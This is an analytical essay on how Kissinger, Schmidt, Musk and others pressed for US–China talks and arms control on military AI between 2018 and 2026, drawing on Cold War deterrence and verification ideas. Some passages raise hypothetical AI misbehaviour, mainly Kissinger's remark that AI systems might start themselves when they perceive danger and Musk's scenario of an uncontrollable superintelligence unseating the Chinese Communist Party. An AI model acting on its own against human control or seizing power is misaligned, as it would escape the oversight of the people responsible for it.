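# Kissinger, Musk, Schmidt and the case for US–China talks on AI, 2018–2026

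## The people and the Cold War ideas they drew on

Between 2018 and 2026 a small group of retired statesmen and technology executives tried to influence how the United States deals with China over dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). The main figures were Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state; Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear strategy; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison called for the American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI arms control in person. Musk called for a pause in AI development and reported, after a visit to Beijing, that Chinese leaders took the danger seriously. In March 2025 Schmidt proposed a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states would deter each other by threatening sabotage.

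In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) described the wider dialogue that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the summit contained the agreement. It is much less clear whether Kissinger, Schmidt or the others influenced these talks. None of the five could negotiate for Washington, and officials in both capitals had their own motives for talking. The men's proposals are well documented, but there is rather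 little evidence of their effects.

### The five men

Kissinger (1923–2023) was national security adviser and then secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. In 1971, when the United States and China had no official ties, he travelled secretly to Beijing to arrange Nixon's visit, and Chinese leaders considered him an "old friend" for the rest of his life. He made more than 100 trips to China. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), he made most of them after leaving office in 1977.

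Allison was the founding dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, advised the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan and served as an assistant secretary of defense under Bill Clinton. He made his name with *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, and later wrote *Destined for War* (2017), on whether the United States and a rising China can avoid war. Xi received him in March 2024, along with a group of American executives and academics.

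Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, recalls that he wanted to keep the company in China even after a major cyberattack on it in 2009, because he believed its presence would help the country become more open. Google withdrew its search engine from the mainland in 2010. Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president on the AI rivalry with China.

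Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft, where his posts included chief technical officer and chief research and strategy officer, and he sat for years on presidential advisory councils. He wrote *Genesis* (2024) with Kissinger and Schmidt. According to his biography from Planet Word, a museum in Washington, he also co-chairs an unofficial dialogue with China on AI. He therefore probably had the most regular Chinese contacts on the subject of anyone in this group.

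Unlike the other four, Musk was running companies while he commented on China and AI. Tesla builds cars in Shanghai, and Chinese ministers received him in 2023 as the head of a large foreign manufacturer. That same year he founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI and Google. He therefore had a financial interest in both Beijing's goodwill and the progress of AI, which is a reason for caution about his remarks on either. He held a temporary post in Trump's administration in early 2025, but his job was to cut federal spending, and he had no authority to negotiate with China.

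On his last trip to Beijing, in July 2023, when he was 100, Kissinger had better access in one respect than the US government did. The BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023) reports that Xi welcomed him at the Diaoyutai guesthouse, where the secret talks had taken place half a century earlier. Kissinger also met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions and whom Beijing had kept from meeting his US counterpart the month before. The State Department stressed that Kissinger had gone of his own accord, though it thought he might brief officials on his return. Geo News' *After repeated US diplomatic duds, Henry Kissinger steals show in China* (2023) quotes a White House spokesman, John Kirby, calling it "unfortunate" that a private citizen could talk to the defence minister when the United States could not. But Wen-ti Sung, a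 political scientist at the Australian National University, told the BBC that Beijing might offer token gestures afterwards and would otherwise follow its own national interests.

### What they took from the nuclear age

The five men's proposals, and the arguments over them, draw on five ideas that strategists developed during the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain from it. The threat needs capability, meaning that the state has the means to carry it out, and credibility, meaning that its rival believes it would. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy confronted the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev over nuclear missiles in Cuba. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) recounts that American intelligence estimated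 at the time that even after a successful American first strike, the Soviet reply might kill 62 million Americans. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, but the surviving Soviet force would still have been enough to make an attack disastrous for the United States. Kennedy blockaded the island and bargained instead. Even so, he put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to *The National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024).

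Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. It was more a situation than a policy, and both superpowers tried and failed to escape it. Each had spread its weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited both sides' missile defences, makes sense only in light of MAD. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might strike first, destroy much of the enemy's force on the ground and intercept the rest. Its rival would then have a reason to fire before that could happen. By leaving themselves open to retaliation, Washington and Moscow each gave the other less reason to fire early in a crisis. The bargain worked because neither side expected to build a defence that the other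 could not overwhelm with more missiles, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Arms control means agreed or tacit limits that rivals place on weapons or their use to reduce the danger of war. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre count the superpowers' unwritten restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs among its successes. The best-known formal case is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced treaties in 1972 and 1979 that capped missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers because these were missile silos and submarine tubes, which are large and take a long time to build. Warheads were much harder to count, and the number on each missile kept rising under the 1972 agreement. According to Lamberth and Scharre, SALT also had the advantages that only two states had to agree and that the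 rules covered what they built in peacetime, not what their commanders did in war.

This kind of success is uncommon. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected an American plan to hand all atomic weapons to an international authority. Limits on launchers came a quarter of a century later, when neither side could hope to destroy the other's arsenal. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that states weigh how horrible or destabilising a weapon is against its military value, and that value usually wins. Governments have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are more terrible but far more useful to them. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, which both American and Chinese planners regard as decisive. The Cold War treaties were also in poor shape by the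 time people began holding them up as a model for AI. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), records that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in New START, the last agreement limiting long-range arsenals, in 2023.

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to further states or to terrorists. SALT capped what two existing nuclear powers could hold, whereas the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed to stop new ones from appearing. Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s; today there are nine. Allison explains the superpowers' cooperation by the order of their preferences. Each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, but failing that, each preferred a world of two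 to a world of many, and so two bitter enemies had a common interest in keeping others out. Other things helped. Enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant, which is hard to build and hard to hide, and American promises of protection persuaded some allies that they had no need of a bomb. (Britain and France built theirs anyway.)

Another of Allison's examples of shared interest concerns accidents more than the spread of weapons. American engineers developed permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a warhead without the president's authorisation. It was then in the United States' interest for the Soviet Union to have equivalent locks, since missiles from an unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American cities.

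Verification means checking that the other side keeps an agreement. For SALT and the ABM Treaty, the parties relied mainly on their own intelligence, above all satellites, and had agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Satellites worked because silos and radar stations stay in one place and are visible from orbit. Lamberth and Scharre, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, note that the openness that reassures a rival about compliance may also show it where to strike. Satellites eased this problem because a photograph could prove that a silo existed without letting a foreign inspector inside. Kissinger and Allison conceded that AI development is hard to observe and that its products can't be counted like missiles.

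### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks between rivals into tracks. DefenseScoop (2024) defines Track I as formal meetings between professional diplomats and other government insiders. Track II talks are led by experts and practitioners from outside government, many of them former officials.

Since about 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II channel on AI between the United States and China. Two of its American participants, the former officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman argues that officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion on a single problem, whereas outsiders can try out ideas that governments can then adopt or disown completely. He does not claim that such a group has more access than diplomats do. Hass adds that progress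 is uneven and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing. Both men are describing their own project, so they are not neutral about its usefulness, and neither names a government decision that came out of it. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that experts who meet to discuss the dangers of advanced AI may spread knowledge of how to build it or reveal what their own side's systems can do.

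The word "unofficial" also fits the American side better than the Chinese side. The Aspen Strategy Group, an American foreign policy forum, held its third Track II dialogue with China in San Francisco in November 2023. Its *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* records that the partner was the Party School of the ruling Communist Party's Central Committee. Kissinger's talk with Xi that July fits neither definition, because Xi was a head of state.

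### The situation in 2022 and 2023

Two events in the autumn of 2022 made the subject urgent. In October the Biden administration imposed export controls that limited the sale to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. At the end of November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed the general public what large language models could do. President Joe Biden presented the export controls partly as a help to American industry, but The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council also wanted to slow the Chinese military's development of AI weapons and give governments time to work out rules, a purpose the newspaper called arms control. But China had agreed to nothing, and one state denying a technology to another is closer to nonproliferation with a single target. The United States was also ahead. Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that only the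 two countries had the talent, institutions and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, but that China still lagged in making advanced semiconductors, while its large technology companies were building Chinese-language counterparts to ChatGPT. Beijing was unlikely to overlook that a country in the lead has an obvious motive for proposing limits to the one behind it.

*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, called it unlikely that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a nonproliferation system while running another aimed at China. The Cold War is a partial counterexample, because Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the SALT negotiations. But the Soviet Union did not depend on American parts for its warheads, while Chinese AI companies in 2023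 still wanted American-designed chips. The export controls therefore restricted the same technology that the two governments would have been meeting to discuss.

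## First warnings and first proposals, 2018–2022

Kissinger became interested in AI by accident, when he was in his nineties and had no technical training. He wrote in The Atlantic's *How the Enlightenment Ends* (June 2018) that three years earlier, at a conference on transatlantic affairs, he had been about to skip a session on AI when the speaker began to describe a computer program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go. The program had learned by playing against itself. In December 2021, when he and Schmidt gave the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he added that Schmidt, whom he hardly knew at the time, had stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. After the conference, Kissinger organised informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities. These led to a smaller group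 made up of Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist who became dean of a new college of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

In the 2018 essay, Kissinger compared AI with the printing press, which had helped reason replace religious doctrine as the main authority in Europe. He wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas spread by a new technology, whereas AI was a powerful technology that still lacked a philosophy. He worried that AI would misread its instructions because it lacked context, that it would change how people think and what they value, and that it would reach conclusions it could not explain.

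Some of Kissinger's technical claims were shaky. He wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives", but the Go program he described had a single fixed aim, winning, which its engineers had chosen. His better point was that a machine with a fixed aim can reach it in ways its makers did not foresee, and he returned to this whenever he talked about war.

Kissinger proposed no arms control in the essay and did not name China, though he noted that other countries had made AI a national project. He called for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to work out a national vision, and he complained that governments tended to study AI's uses in security and intelligence and to neglect its effect on human life. Congress created a commission on AI that year, chaired by Schmidt, but gave it a national security mandate, the emphasis Kissinger had criticized.

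### The argument from secrecy

On 28 February 2019, Kissinger spoke at the launch of MIT's new College of Computing. Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, asked whether his experience with nuclear weapons made him think that AI needed similar rules. According to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Kissinger replied that arms control had been a "theory of numbers", a matter of reducing how many weapons each country held. He said the transparency this required would be very hard to establish for AI, and so "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons."

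He developed the point that August with Schmidt and Huttenlocher in *The Metamorphosis*, an article in The Atlantic. They begin with nuclear deterrence, where a thousand missiles are just as deadly after the enemy has counted them. The missiles may even deter better, because an enemy can't fear a force he doesn't know exists. Each superpower could therefore let the other count its launchers with little harm to its own security, and the counting reassured both.

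The three men expected military AI to work differently. Much of its value would come from weapons and tactics that a state develops in secret, by simulation, and that its enemy has not anticipated. If one navy runs millions of simulated battles and finds a way of flying drones that defeats another navy's air defences, disclosing the method would let the other navy adjust its defences and perhaps copy the tactics. But two governments can hardly agree to limit a capability that neither will describe, so a state would have to give up its advantage to begin negotiating about it. This argument goes further than the familiar complaint that software is hard to inspect, because both governments would have a reason to keep inspectors out even if inspection were easy.

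If both sides hide their capabilities, neither can judge what it would face in a war. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked whether fear of unknown weapons would make governments more inclined to strike first, but left the question open. A government unsure of its rival's strength might hold back, or it might attack before a suspected weapon was ready. They were surer about the incentive to hide, which they thought "could mean absolute insecurity". At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021, Kissinger added that a government that warns its rival about a dangerous use of AI may teach the rival something it had not yet thought of.

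Cold War treaties never required either side to reveal everything. The superpowers counted the missile tubes on submarines but kept the submarines' positions and the designs of their warheads secret. Two governments could likewise reach agreements on AI while keeping their methods to themselves. For instance, they could promise never to let a computer launch nuclear missiles, because that promise concerns what commanders do with a system and does not require either government to reveal how good its software is. Kissinger's argument is therefore much stronger against limits on what AI systems can do than against rules for using them. It also does not count against sharing safety devices, such as the electronic warhead locks that Allison admires, because the danger there is that a rival does not know how to make them.

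Kissinger did not treat the question as settled. Wladawsky-Berger (2019), a technology writer who attended the MIT event, reports that Friedman ended by asking what would count as success for the college in ten years. Kissinger hoped, among other things, for concepts comparable to the arms control ideas he had worked with fifty years earlier. "We don't have that yet," he said. Wladawsky-Berger took him to mean concepts for controlling cyberattacks that use AI, so his hope may have been narrower than it sounds. Kissinger had still identified an obstacle in 2019 without offering a way round it, and that obstacle bears on his proposals of 2022 and 2023.

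### What Schmidt's commission recommended

*The Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), issued on 1 March 2021, set out a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". The commissioners warned that China could soon replace the United States as the leading AI power, a warning covered in The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). That December, Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that the annual defence act had adopted about half of the commission's recommendations, though this was his own count and he was speaking mainly of research and work with allies. It is still the clearest case before 2023 of Schmidt's work reaching American law, and it was part of an effort to outcompete China.

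NSCAI covered military risk in a separate chapter. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each step. States had not agreed on a definition of such weapons. No one could verify a ban, because foreign inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside the weapons, which no government was likely to allow. The commissioners also expected that Russia and China would not keep any promise they made.

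The commissioners nevertheless wanted the United States to declare publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to repeat this in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. They wanted it then to press Russia and China to make the same declaration. They conceded that nobody could verify these declarations either, but thought that they could still steady relations. Each country would have less reason to build a risky automated launch system if it was confident that the others were not building one.

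The commissioners called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, but what they describe is closer to an assurance game, in which each side would prefer to refrain as long as it trusts the other to refrain too. Promises can help in an assurance game, but an unverifiable promise is worthless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The distinction also explains why the commission could dismiss Chinese promises on autonomous weapons and yet ask for one on nuclear launches. A commander may well want autonomous drones even if the enemy has none, whereas few leaders would choose to let a computer start a nuclear war.

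A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a system that retaliates without them, and the commission noted reports that Russia had once installed one, known as the "dead hand". Chinese participants in Track II talks had also been hesitant to say that Beijing would commit to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. If either country refused, the commissioners wanted Washington to mount an international campaign condemning it. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together at Lima in November 2024. The commission had recommended it first, but that does not show that it caused the agreement.

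The commission also proposed talks with China on how AI could make a crisis more dangerous, modelled on the Strategic Security Dialogue that the United States already had with Russia. It recommended research into ways of verifying future agreements without exposing military secrets. It suggested building features into advanced weapons that would make them harder for others to copy or misuse, and possibly sharing those features with Moscow and Beijing. The secrecy argument does not apply to this idea, just as it does not apply to the warhead locks.

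### "The Age of AI" and the Fortune claim

Later in 2021 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher published *The Age of AI*, about what AI would do to knowledge, politics and war. According to Gardels in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, the book proposes that the leaders of rival powers speak to each other regularly, and that the leading cyber and AI powers compare their military doctrines so that each understands the other's intentions and red lines. It also proposes that nuclear states review their fail-safe systems and protect their command and early-warning networks against cyberattack.

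Above all, the three wanted more time for decisions. They feared that machines would act faster than people could judge, and that a crisis would get out of hand before any leader had chosen war. They accepted that some defences would have to be automatic, but wanted people to keep the final decision on using advanced weapons. They also urged rivals to agree on a way to slow irrevocable decisions to the pace of human thought. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt said the greatest worry was a launch-on-warning system, one that fires as soon as its sensors report an attack, because the computer might be mistaken. He wanted diplomats to discuss this before a disaster, whereas Kissinger and his colleagues had worked out nuclear doctrine only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

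None of this required the two sides to reveal their best systems, and most of it concerned how armed forces use AI. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the authors argued that if the United States and its allies halted AI development, the world would be "less balanced" and not more peaceful, because less democratic governments would keep building the most powerful weapons.

The book proposed that the major AI powers undertake a "systematic nonproliferation effort backed by diplomacy and the threat of force", aimed at "aspiring acquirers" who wanted the technology for unacceptably destructive purposes. The proposal follows the pattern of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

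Schmidt had been describing a scenario in which a country six months behind in AI realises that it will never catch up and considers bombing the leader's data centres. In June 2025 Goldman (2025) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* that Schmidt had introduced this scenario, along with the doctrine of MAIM, in *The Age of AI*.

The doctrine, MAIM, is misattributed. Schmidt set it out in March 2025 with different co-authors, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. The claim about the scenario has little support. Goldman quotes no passage from the book, and in the passages that Gardels quotes, the leading powers would jointly threaten newcomers with force, whereas under MAIM they threaten each other. Schmidt's own description from December 2021 doesn't fit the claim either. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a race to general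 intelligence, meaning AI with something like human creativity, might lead to "another nuclear arms race". He said the book treated this only as a possibility because its authors did not know when it could occur.

Parts of the later idea were already in circulation. The 2019 essay raised the question of striking first. Schmidt said at the same lecture that the United States would want to reach general intelligence before any other country, since a rival could use it against Americans. If Chinese leaders reasoned the same way, they would have a motive for sabotage, but Schmidt did not draw that conclusion in 2021.

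### Aspen and the cathedral

In July 2022 Schmidt spoke at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual gathering of officials and experts in Colorado. AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach* reports that he thought the United States and China might need a "deterrence treaty" for AI. The phrase is confusing because deterrence relies on threats rather than consent, and the agreement he described contained no threat. It would cover "AI surprises" and be modelled on what he called the no-surprise rule, under which a country notifies others before it tests a missile, and they can watch the launch and use it to train their own defence systems.

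Schmidt dated the rule to the early Cold War, though the formal agreements came later. The United States and the Soviet Union first promised notice of certain missile launches in 1971 and broadened the duty in 1988, so that neither side would mistake a test for an attack. Schmidt saw a similar danger with AI. Americans who saw China as corrupt or communist, and Chinese who saw America as failing, would each be quick to conclude that the other was "up to something". One side would then arm as a precaution and provoke the other.

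The analogy with missile launches is imperfect. A launch is visible on radar, so a country that announces one gives away little that its rival would not soon see. Training a new AI model is not visible in this way, and a government that announced an alarming new capability would give its rival the kind of information that Kissinger had called a weapon. A notice rule would also need a definition of a surprise, and Schmidt's reported remarks contain none. Such a rule might still work for events that become public anyway, or for accidents, where both sides want the warning.

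He was blunter about the lack of anyone to negotiate with. "Who in the U.S. government would work with us?" he asked, adding that things were even worse on the Chinese side: "Who do we call?" This was a fair criticism of both governments in 2022, and it did not depend on the missile analogy. Even a modest agreement to exchange warnings needs an official on each side with the authority to send and answer them.

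On 16 November 2022, Kissinger, then 99, told a forum at Washington National Cathedral by video that without limits on AI, the leading powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe". Ignatius reported the event in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger said that AI systems, unlike nuclear weapons, might start themselves because they perceived a danger. He suggested Biden tell Xi that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions on AI in war, that neither could gain a one-sided advantage, and that they should begin with the principle that they would not fight a high-tech war against each other. Each country could then set up a small institution to inform its leader of the dangers and keep in touch with its counterpart.

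This is very different from Kissinger's position in the MIT talk. Treating the other side's ignorance as one of your best weapons assumes that a one-sided advantage is possible and worth having. If it isn't possible, secrecy loses most of its value and the case against negotiating becomes much weaker. Kissinger doesn't explain the change in the remarks that Ignatius quotes. He may have meant that neither side could win a war with such weapons, whatever it kept secret, which is roughly what MAD had meant for nuclear forces. But nobody had shown that this was true of AI, and both governments were spending heavily on the assumption that it wasn't.

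The pledge not to fight had a precedent too. In 1973 Kissinger negotiated an agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to act to prevent nuclear war. Four months later, during the October Arab–Israeli war, the United States put its forces on higher nuclear alert to warn the Soviet Union. The small institutions seem the more useful half of Kissinger's proposal, since they would have supplied the contacts Schmidt could not find.

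It was unclear whether Beijing would agree to talks on AI. Ignatius notes that China had long refused nuclear arms control talks, and that American officials expected it to keep refusing until its arsenal matched those of the United States and Russia. Asked in 2021 whether Chinese leaders were open to discussing AI, Kissinger had answered, "I don't know." Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, heard Kissinger directly at the cathedral, where she was on the panel with Schmidt. She shared the concern, but Ignatius does not report that she promised to act on it.

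By that autumn, Kissinger wanted the two presidents to begin by agreeing on a principle, and Schmidt wanted a working arrangement for warnings. Schmidt also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. He had praised the Trump administration for restricting China's access to the most advanced chipmaking machines, and had urged Washington to work with Japan against China's progress in AI. He did not explain why Beijing should trust a warning system proposed by people trying to keep it behind. Neither man thought the most powerful machines were close. Schmidt had guessed in 2021 that computers able to set their own goals were about fifteen years away, and at the cathedral, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kissinger talked about what military machines would be like in fifty years.

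## Musk's claim that Chinese leaders took AI risk seriously, 2023

In 2021 Kissinger said he did not know whether Chinese leaders were open to discussing AI. In June 2023, a few days after returning from China, Musk said he had warned senior officials there about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and that he thought they had taken the warning seriously. That March he had signed an open letter that, according to Edgerton of Bloomberg, asked researchers to pause work on powerful language models until there were shared safety protocols. His account of the Chinese response mattered because Americans who opposed a pause usually argued that China would not join one.

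### The visit

Musk landed in Beijing on 30 May 2023, on his first trip to China in more than three years. He hardly tweeted about it, so MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) pieced together his 44 hours there from official announcements and sightings on Chinese social media. On the first day he met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, and dined with the head of CATL, which makes batteries for Tesla. On the second he met the commerce and industry ministers and, according to Reuters, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the sixth-ranking official in the Communist Party. He then flew to Shanghai, where he visited Tesla's factory and met the city's Party secretary, and left on 1 June.

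Three ministries published accounts of their meetings with Musk, and none mentions a warning about AI. In *Qin Gang Meets with Chief Executive Officer of Tesla Elon Musk* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), Qin compares US–China relations to driving a car, and Musk opposes cutting supply chains between the two countries. *China's commerce minister meets Elon Musk* (Zhong, 2023) summarises the commerce ministry's statement, which covers trade, Tesla's growth and Musk's thanks for help to the Shanghai factory during the pandemic. The industry ministry said its meeting was about electric cars and "intelligent connected vehicles", according to AFP's *Musk, China industry minister hold talks on 'new energy vehicles'* (2023). Those cars run on AI software, but they are a very different subject from superintelligence. Neither Musk nor the government announced the meeting with Ding, and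 Tesla published no accounts of its own.

This silence is weak evidence against Musk. Ministries choose what goes into such statements, and these three wanted foreign investors to feel welcome. A press officer would have had good reason to leave out a foreign billionaire's warning that the Party might lose power. If by "senior leadership" Musk meant someone above the rank of minister, he was most likely referring to Ding, and there is no Chinese account of that meeting. Still, Musk later said he had spent a good amount of time on AI safety in these conversations, and nothing from the Chinese side supports this.

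On the day Musk landed, Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the Party body that oversees security policy. The meeting was unrelated to Musk's visit, and its agenda had presumably been set before he arrived. In the State Council's published account, the commission calls for work to "maintain political security" and, in the same sentence, to improve the governance of network data and artificial intelligence. A report carried by PBS described the statement as reflecting a tension between the government's wish to lead the world in new technology and its fear of the social and political harm that technology might do. So Musk was right that China's leaders regarded AI as a security matter, but the official account does not show that they feared a machine escaping human control.

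### What Musk said he heard

Musk first described his conversations on 5 June, in a live audio discussion on Twitter with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. AFP's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) quotes him at some length. He said he had told officials that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence developed in China would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government". He said of their reply, "I think they took that concern to heart." He also said it was his "understanding" from the conversations that China would be "initiating AI regulation". He did not name or quote any official, and The National's *Elon Musk says China looking to initiate AI regulations* (2023) notes that he did not elaborate.

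Musk reported learning only that his Chinese hosts planned to regulate AI. He inferred that they had taken the larger danger seriously, and he marked this as his own view by saying "I think". His hosts also had little reason to argue with him, since he was one of the most important foreign investors in the country.

On 6 July Musk spoke by video at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which is backed by Chinese government agencies. In the version of the speech in *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (He, 2023), he said China would be "great at anything it puts its mind to", including AI. DesignRush's *Elon Musk Renews Push for Tighter AI Regulations* quotes his warning that machines smarter than all humans at everything are "something we should be concerned about". He also called for more oversight and repeated a promise to share Tesla's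 self-driving discoveries with rivals, according to The Star's *Elon Musk lauds China's AI prowess while warning of tech's dangers* (2023). Qu and Cao's *Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI* notes that he did not address the American export controls on chips, which were the main dispute between the two governments over AI.

Musk made his fullest claim on 12 July, in another live discussion on Twitter. The other speakers were Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Musk said he had warned China's leaders that a superintelligence could take power from the Party. In *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, Butts reports that Musk thought the warning had "resonated", because "no government wants to find itself unseated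 by a digital superintelligence". Musk said that he and the world leaders he had met, including those in China, were in "strong agreement" on the need for oversight. When Khanna pressed him on whether Beijing would join other countries in regulating AI, he answered that it was "definitely interested in working in a cooperative international framework".

This last claim does not appear in AFP's account of the June remarks, in which Musk spoke only of regulation inside China. He had not returned to Beijing between the two conversations. He may have left it out the first time, since Kennedy's programme covered many subjects. But "definitely" is a strong word for an impression he reported six weeks later without naming who gave it to him.

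At a regular briefing the next day, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about Musk's remarks. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said China was willing to increase exchanges on "AI security governance" and to promote an international mechanism "with universal participation". Wang neither confirmed nor denied what Musk said he had heard, and he did not address superintelligence or the Party's hold on power. His answer does support the most modest version of Musk's claim, that Beijing would take part in international discussion of AI.

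### Why the Party might fear a superintelligence

Musk's argument relies on Chinese leaders' self-interest, not their goodwill. If someone in China built a machine far more capable than any person, and nobody could control it, the Party could lose power to it. The Party guards its monopoly on power closely, so it has reason to supervise anyone who might build such a machine. Allison's example of the warhead locks also relies on self-interest, since Moscow did not need to like Americans to want its own missiles under control.

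This first step is strong if the listener accepts that a superintelligence might be uncontrollable. A ruler who expects to control it will instead conclude that whoever builds it first will have unmatched power.

The second step, from fear to cooperation, is much weaker. A party afraid of losing power to AI could restrict how developers build the most powerful systems, at home or by agreement with other countries, as Musk hoped. It could also censor chatbots, since it already understands the threat from a chatbot that criticises it, or race to build the most powerful systems first. Musk's warning concerned a superintelligence developed in China, but one developed in California would endanger the Party at least as much, and Chinese restraint would not prevent it. A leader who believed Musk completely might therefore want an agreement that also bound the Americans, or he might equally decide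 that he could not rely on one and should build superintelligence first.

Whether to race depends on what each government believes will happen to the winner. If both are convinced that the first country to build a superintelligence will lose control of it, neither wants to win, and each needs only to be confident that the other has understood this. Schmidt's commission, perhaps without realising it, saw the same kind of assurance game in computers that launch nuclear missiles. If either government expects the winner to stay in control, the race continues.

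Musk feared AI but chose to build it anyway, launching xAI on the day he spoke to Khanna and Gallagher. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* quotes him as saying he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way". A Chinese official could give the same reason for backing a Chinese laboratory. Musk asked little of Washington. He suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about the technology before moving to oversight, and he thought an industry body like the one that rates American films would be useful. In the same conversation he predicted superintelligence within five or six years.

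### China's rules on generative AI

If Chinese officials told Musk that regulation was coming, they were telling him something already public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had released draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) on 11 April, seven weeks before he arrived. Public comment closed on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The preamble to the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), dates the approval of the final version to an internal meeting on 23 May, a week before Musk landed. The regulator published the rules on 13 July, hours after his conversation with the two congressmen, and they took effect on 15 August.

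Musk therefore cannot have prompted the rules. Officials may have changed details between May and July, since six other agencies also had to agree to the text, but nothing connects any change with him. The word "initiating" was also wrong, because the draft refers to earlier Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and video. The sequence does make it more believable that Musk was told regulation was coming. Jin Zhuanglong, the industry minister he met on 31 May, was among the officials who signed the final rules, and Jin or a similar official could easily have mentioned them.

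The content of the rules is a better test of the claim. The April draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), has 21 articles. Article 4 requires AI-generated content to reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and prohibits, among other things, subversion of state power, incitement of separatism and false information. A company must submit to a security assessment before it opens a service to the public. If its model produces forbidden content, it has three months to retrain the model to prevent a recurrence. Users must register under their real identities.

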